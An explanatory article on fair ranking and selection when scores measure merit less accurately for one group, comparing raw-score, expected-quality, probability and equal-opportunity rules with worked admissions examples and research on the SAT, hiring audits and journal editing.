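# Fair ranking and selection when scores are less accurate for some groups: what equal opportunity costs

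## How can a score be less accurate for one group than for another?

Fair selection is harder when someone has to pick a limited number of candidates by a score that tracks merit more closely in one group than in another. College admissions is the standard example, and hiring and the ranking of search results are others. A selector who wants only the best candidates, whatever their group, may then find fewer of the good candidates in the group with the less accurate scores. Economists have written about this since the early 1970s, mostly under the heading of statistical discrimination. Test specialists also study it, and computer scientists came to it later, through ranking algorithms.

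A college might have two groups of 1,000 applicants each, equally able on average and equally varied in ability. The admissions office wants to know each applicant's true quality, such as how well the applicant would do in the college's courses, but cannot see it directly. Applicants in the first group come from high schools the office has dealt with for years. Its readers know how hard it is to get an A at each school, the transcripts list plenty of advanced courses, and the teachers who write the letters have written many before. Applicants in the second group come from schools that rarely send anyone. Their transcripts list few advanced courses, partly because the schools offer few, and the readers have never heard of the teachers. Even though the office scores everyone in good faith, its scores for the second group are farther from the applicants' true quality, too high for some and too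 low for others. The first group is called the precisely measured group, and the second is called the noisily measured group.

### Bias and noise

Bias is systematic error that moves a whole group's scores up or down. Suppose the readers mark everyone in the second group five points too low. Once the office learns this, for instance by comparing past scores with students' later grades, it can remove the bias by adding five points to every score in that group. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) treats a constant gap like this as inconsequential, in a footnote, because it doesn't affect the test's reliability. That holds only if the size of the bias is known, since an unknown bias stays in the scores and does separate damage.

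Noise is random error that averages to zero within a group, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score in the group can't remove it. Suppose two applicants in the noisily measured group both score 60, but one has a true quality of 48 and got lucky, while the other has a true quality of 62 and was slightly unlucky. The office sees the same group and the same score for both, so any adjustment it makes will move them by the same amount. It could tell them apart only with new information about them as individuals. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) shows that a school that weighs several parts of an application at once has the same problem. It can correct for a difference in average error between groups but generally not for a difference in variance.

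### The standard model

The usual model goes back to a three-page article by the economist Edmund Phelps, *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (1972). Phelps's employer wants to know a worker's skill, sees only a fallible test score and the worker's group, and uses both. Aigner and Cain wrote the idea down as a simple equation:

score = true quality + noise

True quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. So does the noise, which averages zero and has no connection with how good the candidate is. The amount of noise can differ between the groups. Reliability, a term from the theory of mental testing, is the share of the variation in a group's scores that reflects true quality:

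reliability = variance of true quality ÷ variance of scores

The variance of scores is the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise, so reliability ranges from 0, when the score is all noise, to 1, when there is no noise. Reliability also equals the squared correlation between score and true quality.

Now give the college's applicants some numbers. In both groups true quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10 and therefore a variance of 100. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 in the precisely measured group and 10 in the noisily measured group. A selector who knows all this can work out the best guess about any applicant:

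expected true quality = (1 − reliability) × group average + reliability × score

| | Precisely measured group | Noisily measured group |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of noise | 25 | 100 |
| Variance of scores | 125 | 200 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected true quality at a score of 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Expected true quality at a score of 30 | 34 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of true quality around that guess | 4.5 | 7.1 |

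The formula moves every score toward the group average, and moves it further when the scores are noisier. A score of 70 is partly merit and partly luck. In the noisily measured group, luck accounts for half of the distance between 70 and the average of 50, so the sensible guess is 60. The formula raises scores that are below the average, because a score of 30, for example, probably reflects some bad luck.

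Extra noise makes raw scores more spread out in the noisily measured group (a standard deviation of 14.1, against 11.2) but makes expected qualities more bunched together (7.1, against 8.9). A selector will therefore see more candidates with extreme values in that group when working from raw scores, and fewer when working from expected quality.

Aigner and Cain also changed Phelps's assumptions. By their account, he assumed for most of his article that the noise was equally large for Black and White workers, and that true ability varied more among Black workers and was lower on average. Those assumptions make the test *more* reliable for Black workers, a result Aigner and Cain called "unappealing." They pointed to a 1973 review by the psychologist Robert Linn, in which the SAT, the American college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for White ones.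 So they assumed equal average ability and let the noise differ, as in the table.

Aigner and Cain also showed that unequal reliability does not by itself lower a group's average pay. If employers hire everyone and pay each worker the expected value of their output, the group with noisier scores earns less at the top of the score range and more at the bottom, and these differences cancel. The whole group is worse off only if employers also dislike risk or there is a cutoff below which nobody gets in. Aigner and Cain thought the cutoff version was more relevant to college admissions than to the labor market. Pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30 percent between Black and White workers with equal schooling seemed to them too large for risk aversion to explain, and they concluded that theories of this kind probably do not account for most labor market discrimination.

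### Where unequal noise comes from

One cause is a shortage of past cases. A college or company that trains a statistical model on its earlier decisions will have fewer examples from a small group, so the model's estimates for that group will be less certain. Better statistical methods do not remove this difference. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) considers a model that makes the best possible use of its data. The model's predicted chance that a candidate is qualified is close to zero or one for the group with plenty of data, but nearer the middle for the group with little data, where it does little to distinguish candidates from one another.

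Missing information can also make scores less accurate for one group, even when the groups are equally large. Rastogi and Joachims give the example of applicants who have no grades from Advanced Placement courses, the college-level classes that some American high schools teach, because their school does not offer any. They also describe a medical trial that recruits patients with and without health insurance. The insured patients have a file of diagnostic tests and the uninsured have very little, so a model can sort the insured well but the uninsured hardly at all. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and Rastogi and Joachims cite earlier studies as evidence that learning methods in actual use produce such disparities.

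Human readers can also judge some groups less accurately than others. Garg and colleagues note that colleges often know more about applicants from privileged backgrounds, partly because they are familiar with the letter writers and transcripts. A letter of praise is more informative to a reader who knows how other students praised by the same writer turned out.

A test can also be less suited to one group than to another. After the SAT changed in 2016, critics complained that its wordier math questions would burden students still learning English. The University of California's research office recorded this complaint in its study of admissions tests (UC Institutional Research and Academic Planning, 2020). Such a burden would add both bias and noise to the scores. The average number of points that English learners lose would be the bias, and a college could in principle add those points back.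 But a nearly fluent student would lose fewer points than one who arrived in the country last year, and that variation is noise if the college can't tell the two students apart.

### Measuring the difference

Researchers can't observe true quality, so they can't compute reliability directly from admissions records. Instead, they look at how well a score predicts some later result. The most detailed figures come from the University of California, where a faculty task force reviewed the use of the SAT and ACT. Its report, published by the UC Academic Senate (2020), covers 90,504 students who entered between 2010 and 2012. For each group, the task force calculated how much of the variation in first-year college grades could be explained by high school grades alone, by SAT scores alone, and by both together.

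| Students | Number | High school grades alone | SAT alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90,504 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Black | 3,652 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Hispanic | 22,522 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| White | 23,046 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Asian | 37,899 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Family income under $30,000 | 20,178 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Family income $120,000 or more | 21,339 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

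Shares that look this small still go with large differences in how students fare. Among students with SAT scores below 700, 35 percent left after one year, compared with 3 percent of those with scores above 1400.

Which group gets the more accurate predictions can depend on the measure. High school grades predicted college grades better for White students than for Black or Hispanic students, and better for rich students than for poor ones. The reverse was true of the SAT in each comparison. When the task force combined the two measures, predictions were almost equally accurate for Black and White students, at 0.17 and 0.18.

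These figures are only a rough guide to reliability. They cover only students who enrolled, and UC gave high school grades a lot of weight in admissions. This narrows the range of grades in the sample and makes grades look less predictive than they would be among all applicants, possibly by different amounts in different groups. First-year college grades are also a noisy measure, since grading is stricter in some courses than in others. Reliability also depends on how much true quality varies within a group. With the same test and the same noise, scores will be more weakly correlated with results in a group of very similar students.

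Some of the SAT's predictive power may come from students' social background. The university's research office found that family income, parental education and ethnicity together accounted for 43 percent of the variation in test scores in 2016, compared with 11 percent of the variation in high school grades. Once the office took background into account, test scores and high school grades predicted first-year grades equally well for the 2015 entrants, and high school grades better predicted whether students stayed on and whether they graduated within four years. Gándara, a member of the task force, recalls in *Why the University of California Should Not Reinstate the SAT/ACT for Admissions* that roughly half the committee thought the test was the best predictor of college performance, while others argued that the statistical models behind that finding were flawed.

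The university stopped using the tests in 2020, against the task force's advice, and the dispute has since resumed. In the summer of 2026, roughly 3,000 current and former professors asked the university to reinstate them, although first-year grades and the share of students returning for a second year had both risen since the change, as Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions*. In November, two researchers told the university's governing board that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted a more diverse pool since the change but that students were less well prepared, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). Rothstein (2026), in *University of California admissions and the SAT*, urges the board to consider the university's public mission, which the private universities now returning to tests do not share.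 A new review is due by June 2027, as LAist reported in *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026). None of these averages directly shows whether scores are less accurate for some groups, because preparation can rise or fall across a whole class while one group's scores become more or less accurate than another's.

The evidence from hiring is less direct. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports a résumé audit, an experiment in which researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applicants and count the callbacks. In 2016 and 2017 the researchers sent 36,880 applications from new graduates to 9,220 advertisements across the United States, assigning names and qualifications at random. For management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men got 18 to 28 percent fewer callbacks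 than White men with the same qualifications. The callback gap between Black and White men was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 points in office and administrative support.

Braun and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the standard model in which employers judge applicants partly by hard evidence, such as a certificate or test result, and partly by impression. The hard evidence is equally precise for everyone, but impressions are noisier for minority applicants, perhaps because employers give them less attention or know less about their backgrounds. Gaps should then be widest in jobs where impressions count most.

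The randomly assigned credentials provided a stronger test. In jobs where employers can screen applicants by verifiable criteria, a sales internship narrowed the callback gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7. The gap in those jobs started at about two points, so the estimates imply that it closed completely, though they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs that depend on judgment, the same credentials did not narrow the gap.

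This fits the idea of noisier impressions, but the noise is an assumption of the model, and the experiment did not measure it. The applicants were invented, so they have no later job performance to compare with the employer's opinion. An employer who simply prefers White men could also act on that preference more easily where the criteria are vague, which might well produce the same pattern of callbacks. The audit is good evidence that equally qualified people get unequal treatment and that the type of job matters, but it is at most suggestive evidence that employers judge some groups less accurately.

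Which group is measured less accurately can also vary. Rastogi and Joachims say that the noisily measured group is often a minority or disadvantaged group, but need not be. In the California figures, the SAT alone predicted least well for White students and for students from the richest families. Linn's review had found in the early 1970s that prediction was less accurate for Black students than for White students. A college that drops the test and relies on high school grades may therefore change which applicants are noisily measured, even if the applicants themselves stay the same.

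## Who is selected when one group's scores are noisier and no fairness rule applies?

When one group's scores are noisier, its applicants' odds of admission depend on how the college uses the scores. A college that takes the highest scores admits more applicants from the noisier group than from the other, while one that accounts for the noise usually admits fewer, even though neither policy involves a preference between the groups.

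Suppose the college with 1,000 applicants in each group has 200 places, enough for 10 percent of all applicants. In each group, true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reliability is 0.9 in the precisely measured group and 0.5 in the noisily measured group, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 in the first group and 1 in the second.

### Taking the highest scores

Under the raw-score rule, the college admits the applicants with the highest observed scores, regardless of group. Noise spreads scores out, so their standard deviation is 1.41 in the noisily measured group but 1.05 in the precisely measured group. To fill its 200 places, the college needs a cutoff of about 1.58. In the precisely measured group 6.7 percent score that high, and in the noisily measured group 13.3 percent do, so the college admits 67 applicants from the first group and 133 from the second.

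Noise lowers as many scores as it raises, but near a high cutoff it moves more applicants above the cutoff than below it. Fewer than 60 applicants in each group have a true quality above 1.58 and could lose a place because of noise. Far more applicants are below that level, and noise will raise some of their scores enough for them to be selected.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, proved that the noisily measured group is always selected at a higher rate when the groups are equally good, true quality and noise follow normal distributions, and the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates. They were considering selectors who either don't know that the noise differs or refuse to use group membership, as in admission by a standardized test. When the selector takes more than half, the precisely measured group is selected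 at a higher rate. A college that rejects only the bottom 10 percent of applicants would reject 13.3 percent of the noisily measured group and 6.7 percent of the precisely measured group. At exactly half, the cutoff falls on the shared average and the rates are equal.

The reversal point moves if the groups' average scores differ. A more general theorem, by Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, gives it as

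reversal point = Φ(difference in average scores ÷ difference in standard deviations of scores)

Both differences are the noisily measured group's figure minus the precisely measured group's, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose the college's readers also unknowingly mark the noisily measured group down by 0.3. The reversal point then falls from 50 percent to about 20 percent. A college that admits 10 percent of applicants would still take more of the noisily measured group than of the other, but one that admits 30 percent would take fewer.

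The best applicants in the noisily measured group are less likely to be admitted than equally good applicants in the precisely measured group. An applicant with a true quality of 2, better than about 98 percent of the others, has a 66 percent chance of admission in the noisily measured group and a 90 percent chance in the precisely measured group. The noisily measured group still gets more places because more of its weaker applicants get high scores by luck.

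### Allowing for the noise

The expected-quality rule selects the candidates with the highest expected true quality, given their score and group. It calculates this with the earlier formula, known as Kelley's formula after the psychologist Truman Kelley. The formula comes from fitting a straight line that predicts true quality from scores within one group. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of true quality and score, divided by the variance of scores. Because a score is true quality plus unrelated noise, that covariance equals the variance of true quality, so the slope is the reliability. The line also passes through the group average, which gives the earlier formula. When true quality and noise are both normally distributed, no other estimate based on the score has a smaller average squared error.

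In the college example, both group averages are 0, so the college calculates expected quality by multiplying each score by 0.9 in the precisely measured group and by 0.5 in the noisily measured group. It admits applicants whose expected quality is at least 1.06, which requires a score of at least 1.17 in the first group and 2.11 in the second. The college now admits 133 applicants from the precisely measured group and 67 from the noisily measured group, the reverse of the result under the raw-score rule.

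The two rules produce the same pair of selection rates but swap which group gets which, because noise widens the spread of raw scores and narrows the spread of expected quality. A group's selection rate depends on how far the cutoff lies above the group's average, measured in that group's own standard deviations. Each rule applies one cutoff to both groups. The relevant standard deviation is 1 ÷ √reliability for raw scores and √reliability for expected quality, so under either rule the cutoff is √(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 1.34 times as far out for one group as for the other. The only distances with that ratio that fill 200 places from two equal groups are 1.50 and 1.11 standard deviations. The precisely measured group faces the 1.50 cutoff under the raw-score rule, and the noisily measured group faces it under the expected-quality rule.

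The swap is exact only when the groups are the same size. If the noisily measured group makes up a fifth of the applicants, the raw-score rule still admits a larger share of it (15.5 percent) than of the precisely measured group (8.6 percent), and the expected-quality rule still admits a smaller share (5.1 percent compared with 11.2 percent).

Emelianov and colleagues also proved that, when the groups are equally good, the expected-quality rule selects the noisily measured group at a lower rate than the other group whenever the rule takes fewer than half of all candidates, and at a higher rate when it takes more than half. Their simulations gave similar results when true quality was not normally distributed and when there were only 50 candidates.

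This result depends on true quality varying equally in both groups. If true quality in the noisily measured group had a variance of 2 instead of 1, with the same noise, its expected qualities would be more spread out than the other group's, and the expected-quality rule would select more of its members. Phelps made a similar assumption for most of his article, which is why Aigner and Cain's change to equal variation made such a difference.

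The rule also depends on the selector's beliefs about each group's average. If the college wrongly believes that the noisily measured group averages −0.3, it lowers every estimate in that group by 0.15, and the group's selection rate drops from 6.7 to 5.3 percent. The same mistake about the precisely measured group would lower estimates by only 0.03, because the college relies much less on that group's average. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) derives a related result for pay. When employers underrate one of two equally skilled populations, the other earns more on average if employers see it more favorably and have more informative measures of its skill.

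Test specialists also object to Kelley's formula. Brennan (2012) notes in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that pulling everyone's score toward a single average keeps candidates in the same order, but pulling men's scores toward the men's average and women's toward the women's almost certainly changes the order. A person who belongs to several groups has a different estimate for each. The estimates are also biased for individuals, even though their errors are smaller across the group. If an applicant in the noisily measured group with a true quality of 2 took the test many times, the scores would average 2 but the estimates would average 1. That is below the cutoff of 1.06, so this applicant has a 45 percent chance of admission, compared with 99 percent for an equally good applicant in the precisely measured group.

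The résumé audit by Braun and colleagues hints at which rule real selectors follow. Its figures imply that White men applying for management jobs got callbacks for roughly one application in five, well under half. At that rate, if employers had noisier impressions of minority applicants and took those impressions at face value, minority applicants should have received more callbacks than White men, but they received fewer. So if noise, and not prejudice, explains the gap, employers must be discounting their impressions, as they would under the expected-quality rule.

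### Ranking by the chance of being qualified

A college may care less about the average quality of its class than about how many students are qualified, meaning that they meet some standard such as finishing a degree. It would then rank applicants by their chance of being qualified. Rastogi and Joachims call this method, known in computer science as the Probability Ranking Principle, by far the most common way of computing a ranking. For a list of any length, it maximizes the expected number of qualified candidates, because replacing a listed candidate with one who has a lower chance of being qualified can only reduce that number.

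*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) shows that this probability rule and the expected-quality rule select the same people when everyone's scores are equally noisy. Both measures rise with the score, so they put candidates in the same order. When noise is unequal, the two rules can select different people, because a candidate's chance of clearing a bar depends on how uncertain the selector is about their quality as well as on the selector's best guess of it.

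Suppose applicants are qualified if their true quality exceeds 1.28, as it does for 10 percent of each group. Two applicants both have an expected quality of 1.06, just enough for admission under the expected-quality rule. The one from the precisely measured group has only a 24 percent chance of being qualified, because their true quality is probably close to 1.06. The one from the noisily measured group has a 38 percent chance, because their true quality could easily be much higher or lower. A college that wants as many qualified students as possible should therefore admit more people from the noisily measured group than the expected-quality rule does. It admits every applicant with at least a 33 percent chance of being qualified.

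| Rule | Lowest score admitted, precisely measured group | Lowest score admitted, noisily measured group | Share admitted, precisely measured group | Share admitted, noisily measured group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.58 | 1.58 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Expected quality | 1.17 | 2.11 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Probability, with the bar at the top 10% | 1.27 | 1.94 | 11.4% | 8.6% |

Statisticians find the same pattern in other ranking problems. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, studied long lists of items measured with differing accuracy, such as genes and basketball players. Ranking by raw measurements filled the top of the list with noisily measured items, while ranking by expected values filled it with precisely measured ones. Their method ranks items by their chance of belonging in the true top group, with the cutoff for that group matched to the length of the list. It reduced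 both distortions but did not remove either.

The probability rule is very sensitive to the position of the bar. With the college still admitting 200 applicants, the results are:

| Share of applicants who are qualified | Share admitted, precisely measured group | Share admitted, noisily measured group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| 7% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 15.5% |

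If half of all applicants are qualified, the college can fill its places with people who almost certainly qualify, nearly all of them from the precisely measured group. If only 1 percent are qualified, hardly anyone's expected quality is high enough, so the college does best by choosing people who might be far better than their estimates, which favors the group with noisier scores. Two colleges using the same scores could therefore favor opposite groups if one defines "qualified" as able to pass its courses and the other as likely to win a major prize.

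Ranking candidates by their chance of clearing a badly placed bar also selects fewer of the right ones. In an example from Gu and Koenker, 5 percent of the items have a true value of 5, 10 percent have a value of 0.5 and the rest have a value of −1. The noise varies widely from item to item. The selector wants the top 5 percent, and no more than a tenth of the selected items may be mistakes. Ranking by the chance of being in the top 5 percent selected 69 percent of those items. Ranking by the chance of being above zero selected 39 percent, because it placed items that were almost certainly a little above zero ahead of items that might be at 5.

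Rastogi and Joachims describe a case where the probability rule excludes an entire group. A college has 12,000 applicants and 500 places, and its staff read applications in the order set by a statistical model. The model has a lot of information about 10,000 of the applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a 90 percent chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1 percent chance. It has little information about the remaining 2,000 and gives each a 10 percent chance. About a tenth of each group is qualified, and the model's predictions are correct on average for both. But the staff fill all 500 places from the applicants with a 90 percent chance, so none of the roughly 200 qualified applicants in the smaller group gets in.

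### Equally good groups, unequal results

Even a well-designed rule makes many mistakes when scores are noisy. Gu and Koenker calculate that if everyone's scores had a reliability of 0.5 and a selector tried to pick the top 10 percent, about 53 percent of those selected would not truly be in the top 10 percent. This would be so even if the selector knew exactly how quality and noise were distributed.

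Giving each group the same number of places doesn't make those selected from each equally good. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, proved that when a selector takes a fixed share of a group, reducing the noise never lowers the share of selected candidates who meet any given standard of true quality. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, and it allows the errors to be related to true quality. If the college took exactly 100 applicants from each group, those from the precisely measured group would average 1.66 and those from the noisily measured group 1.24. An observer who saw only the admitted students might conclude that the noisily measured group was weaker, though the two groups of applicants were equally good.

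When the selector instead keeps a fixed cutoff and lets the number of places vary, as in a licensing exam, more noise can raise the average quality of those who pass. Lu and Smits show that, with normal distributions and noise unrelated to quality, this can happen only if more than about 80 percent of candidates would pass an error-free exam. The cutoff is then far below the average candidate, so noise wrongly fails more people than it wrongly passes. Many of those it fails are only slightly above the cutoff, and losing them raises the average of those who remain. The selection is still worse overall, because the losses from wrongly failing and wrongly passing people grow with the noise. A gap in average quality between the successful members of two groups could therefore come from unequal noise, different cutoffs or a real difference between the groups.

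A version of the same problem arises in academic publishing. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, Heesen and Romeijn (2019) imagine a journal editor who cares only about the quality of papers. Two research programs, one established and one new, produce equally good work, and referees judge both equally well. But the editor knows more of the authors in the established program, so can judge its papers more accurately. Heesen and Romeijn prove that either the editor accepts a larger share of the established program's papers than of the new program's, or the accepted papers from the established program are better on average. Both happen if quality and errors are normally distributed and the journal accepts fewer than half of its submissions.

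The proof uses a value-of-information theorem, which says that extra information that sometimes changes the editor's decisions must improve them on average. The journal therefore gains more per submission from the established program. That gain equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the average amount by which accepted papers exceed the editor's minimum standard, so at least one of the two must be larger for the established program.

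Either outcome helps the established program, which gets more journal space or a better reputation than its work deserves. Heesen and Romeijn call this a "statistical Matthew effect," after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for credit going to those who already have it. They worry that new programs will struggle to attract researchers and science will lose useful variety.

Hiding authors' names from the editor would remove the difference in information, but would make decisions less accurate for the authors the editor knows. Even then, if the established program's papers are better on average and quality is distributed similarly in both programs, a good paper from the new program is generally more likely to be rejected than a good paper from the established one. A larger share of the new program's good papers are only just good enough, and referees misjudge such papers most easily. This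 disadvantage comes from the difference in averages and would remain even if the referees' errors were equally large for both programs.

Heesen and Romeijn present no data from actual journals and say that only empirical study can settle how far their models apply. They concede that their conclusions would probably weaken if editors counted novelty as part of a paper's quality, because papers from a new program would then start with an advantage.

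## What does equal opportunity require when accuracy differs?

Equal opportunity is a requirement about qualified candidates only: they should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. Computer scientists take their definition from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*:

P(selected | qualified, precisely measured group) = P(selected | qualified, noisily measured group)

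Each side is a group's true positive rate, the share of its qualified candidates whom the selector picks. The condition sets no limit on how many unqualified candidates the selector picks from either group. A stricter condition, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, also requires unqualified candidates to have the same chance of being picked in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues offered these conditions as alternatives to demographic parity, which requires the selector to pick the same share of each group. They objected that a selector can meet demographic parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. This can happen without ill will when the selector has little data on one group.

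Test researchers had reached the same condition more than forty years earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces it to a 1973 article by Nancy Cole, who worked for the company behind the ACT. Test theorists came to call it the conditional probability model, but Cole called it the "equal opportunity model" in *Bias in Selection*, a research report for the company. She argued that when a test predicts poorly for one group, the institution should bear the consequences, because an applicant who could succeed is not to blame for the lack of a good test. Hardt and colleagues make much the same argument.

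Hutchinson and Mitchell report a rival definition from the psychologist Robert Guion, who wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with equal probabilities of success have unequal probabilities of being hired. The probability rule meets this standard because it treats applicants with the same estimated chance of success alike. Equal opportunity instead compares the people who would actually succeed. The two definitions agree when the test is perfect, but when it is noisier for one group, the people in that group who would succeed get lower estimated chances on average, so a selector has to choose between the definitions.

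### Finding the two cutoffs

The college again has 200 places. It counts applicants as qualified if their true quality is above 1.28. These are the top 10 percent of each group, so each group of 1,000 has 100 qualified applicants.

An applicant with true quality q gets in if q plus the noise exceeds the cutoff c. When the noise has a standard deviation of s (0.33 in the precisely measured group and 1 in the noisily measured group), the chance of this is Φ((q − c) ÷ s). The true positive rate is the average of that chance over the qualified applicants:

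true positive rate = (1 ÷ 0.10) × ∫ φ(q) Φ((q − c) ÷ s) dq, for q from 1.28 upward

Here φ(q) is the height of the bell curve at q, and 0.10 is the share of applicants who are qualified. The integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily.

Lowering a group's cutoff always raises its true positive rate, so each group has exactly one cutoff that produces any given rate. The college can pick a target rate, find the cutoff that achieves it in each group, and count how many applicants would get in. It then raises the target if places are left over, or lowers it if too many applicants would get in.

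| Target true positive rate | Cutoff, precisely measured group | Cutoff, noisily measured group | Applicants admitted from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.74 | 54 and 109 | 163 |
| 60% | 1.58 | 1.47 | 67 and 149 | 216 |
| 57% | 1.61 | 1.55 | 63 and 137 | 200 |

Cole described essentially this search, using printed tables of the normal distribution. Hardt and colleagues showed that one fixed cutoff per group is enough when scores vary continuously. They also showed that if the score already uses the available information as well as possible, no other rule that satisfies equal opportunity can do better.

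*Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026) applies the same method to applicants grouped by wealth. A university subtracts a different number of points from each group's scores, then applies a single cutoff to everyone. It chooses the deductions so that true positive rates are equal across groups and every place is filled. Subtracting points from a group's scores has the same effect as raising its cutoff by that amount, so this is equivalent to setting a separate cutoff for each group.

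Either version requires the college to know how scores relate to true quality in each group. The college has records of how admitted students turned out but not of how rejected applicants would have done, so it has to estimate part of that relationship.

### Comparing the rules

The table adds true positive rates and success rates to the selection rates given earlier. The success rate is the share of a group's admitted applicants who are qualified. Each cell lists the value for the precisely measured group first.

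| Rule | Share admitted | True positive rate | Success rate of the selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 13.3% and 6.7% | 88% and 37% | 66% and 54% |
| Probability of being qualified | 11.4% and 8.6% | 83% and 43% | 73% and 50% |
| Demographic parity | 10% and 10% | 78% and 47% | 78% and 47% |
| Raw score | 6.7% and 13.3% | 60% and 56% | 89% and 42% |
| Equal opportunity | 6.3% and 13.7% | 57% and 57% | 91% and 42% |

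Under the expected-quality rule, the college admits 88 of the 100 qualified applicants in the precisely measured group but only 37 of the 100 in the noisily measured group. Demographic parity narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Equal opportunity requires closing it, so the college has to admit more than twice as many people from the noisily measured group as from the other, even though the groups are equally good. This is the reverse of the expected-quality rule, which favors the precisely measured group.

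Equal opportunity requires selecting more of the noisily measured group than demographic parity does, wherever the bar is and however many places there are. Suppose the college starts by taking the same share of each group. If the distributions are normal, Lu and Smits's theorem implies that the candidates selected from the precisely measured group are more likely to be qualified than those selected from the other group. Since both groups have the same number of qualified applicants, the precisely measured group has the higher true positive rate. The college can equalize the rates only by taking more from the noisily measured group and fewer from the other.

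When the college admits more than half of all applicants, the expected-quality rule also admits a larger share of the noisily measured group, so the two rules no longer favor different groups.

Cole found the same pattern in a hypothetical case with 400 majority and 100 minority applicants for 100 places. The groups had the same averages and spreads, but the test predicted success less well for the minority. Choosing by expected performance or by chance of success admitted very few minority applicants, while equal opportunity admitted a larger share of the minority than of the majority.

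Equal opportunity equalizes true positive rates across groups, but equally good applicants from different groups still have different chances of admission. An applicant with a true quality of 2 has an 88 percent chance in the precisely measured group and a 67 percent chance in the noisily measured group. For a barely qualified applicant, with a true quality of 1.3, the chances are 17 and 40 percent, respectively. The group averages match because the noisily measured group's higher admission rate among barely qualified applicants offsets its lower rate among the strongest applicants.

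### How the bar and the number of places change the result

How much further equal opportunity goes than demographic parity depends heavily on the bar. With 200 places throughout, the results are:

| Share of applicants who are qualified | Share admitted, precisely and noisily measured | Cutoffs, precisely and noisily measured | True positive rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.7% and 10.3% | 1.37 and 1.79 | 19% |
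| 10% | 6.3% and 13.7% | 1.61 and 1.55 | 57% |
| 1% | 2.3% and 17.7% | 2.11 and 1.31 | 90% |

If half of all applicants are qualified, nearly everyone the college admits is qualified, even in the noisily measured group. Each group's true positive rate then depends almost entirely on how many of its members the college admits, so equal opportunity is close to demographic parity. If only 1 percent are qualified, there are just 20 qualified applicants for the college's 200 places. In the precisely measured group, the college can find most of the qualified applicants by admitting 23 people. In the noisily measured group, qualified applicants' scores are so scattered that the college has to admit 177 people to find the same share, and about 5 percent of those 177 are qualified.

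Which group needs the higher cutoff under equal opportunity also depends on what the college means by "qualified." The noisily measured group needs the higher cutoff when half of all applicants count as qualified, but the lower one when only 1 percent do.

In the main example, with 10 percent qualified, the raw-score rule comes close to equal opportunity only by coincidence. Noise lowers the chance of admission for qualified applicants whose true quality is above the cutoff and raises it for those between the bar and the cutoff. At the raw-score cutoff of 1.58, the two effects nearly cancel. If the college had only 100 places, the cutoff would rise to about 2.05, and most qualified applicants would have true quality below it. The rule would then admit 26 percent of qualified applicants in the precisely measured group and 39 percent in the noisily measured group. With half of all applicants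 qualified and 200 places, it would admit 13 and 25 percent. A rule that ignores group membership can therefore give qualified members of either group the worse chance.

### Why the groups' error rates cannot all match

A selector can make two kinds of mistake. The false negative rate is the share of qualified candidates the selector rejects, which is one minus the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified candidates it accepts.

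Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, proved that if two groups are equally skilled but tests are less accurate for one of them, an employer who holds both to the same standard will more often reject skilled workers and hire unskilled ones from that group. In their model, workers are either skilled or unskilled, and each takes the same number of pass-or-fail tests. Each test gives the wrong result with a fixed probability, which is higher for one group, and the employer hires anyone who passes enough tests.

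Suppose the employer gives three tests and requires two passes. The employer will hire an unskilled worker or reject a skilled one if at least two tests are wrong. The chance of such a mistake is 2.8 percent if each test is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 21.6 percent if each is wrong 30 percent of the time. The general proof works the same way, because a higher chance of error on each test makes it more likely that at least a given number of tests are wrong.

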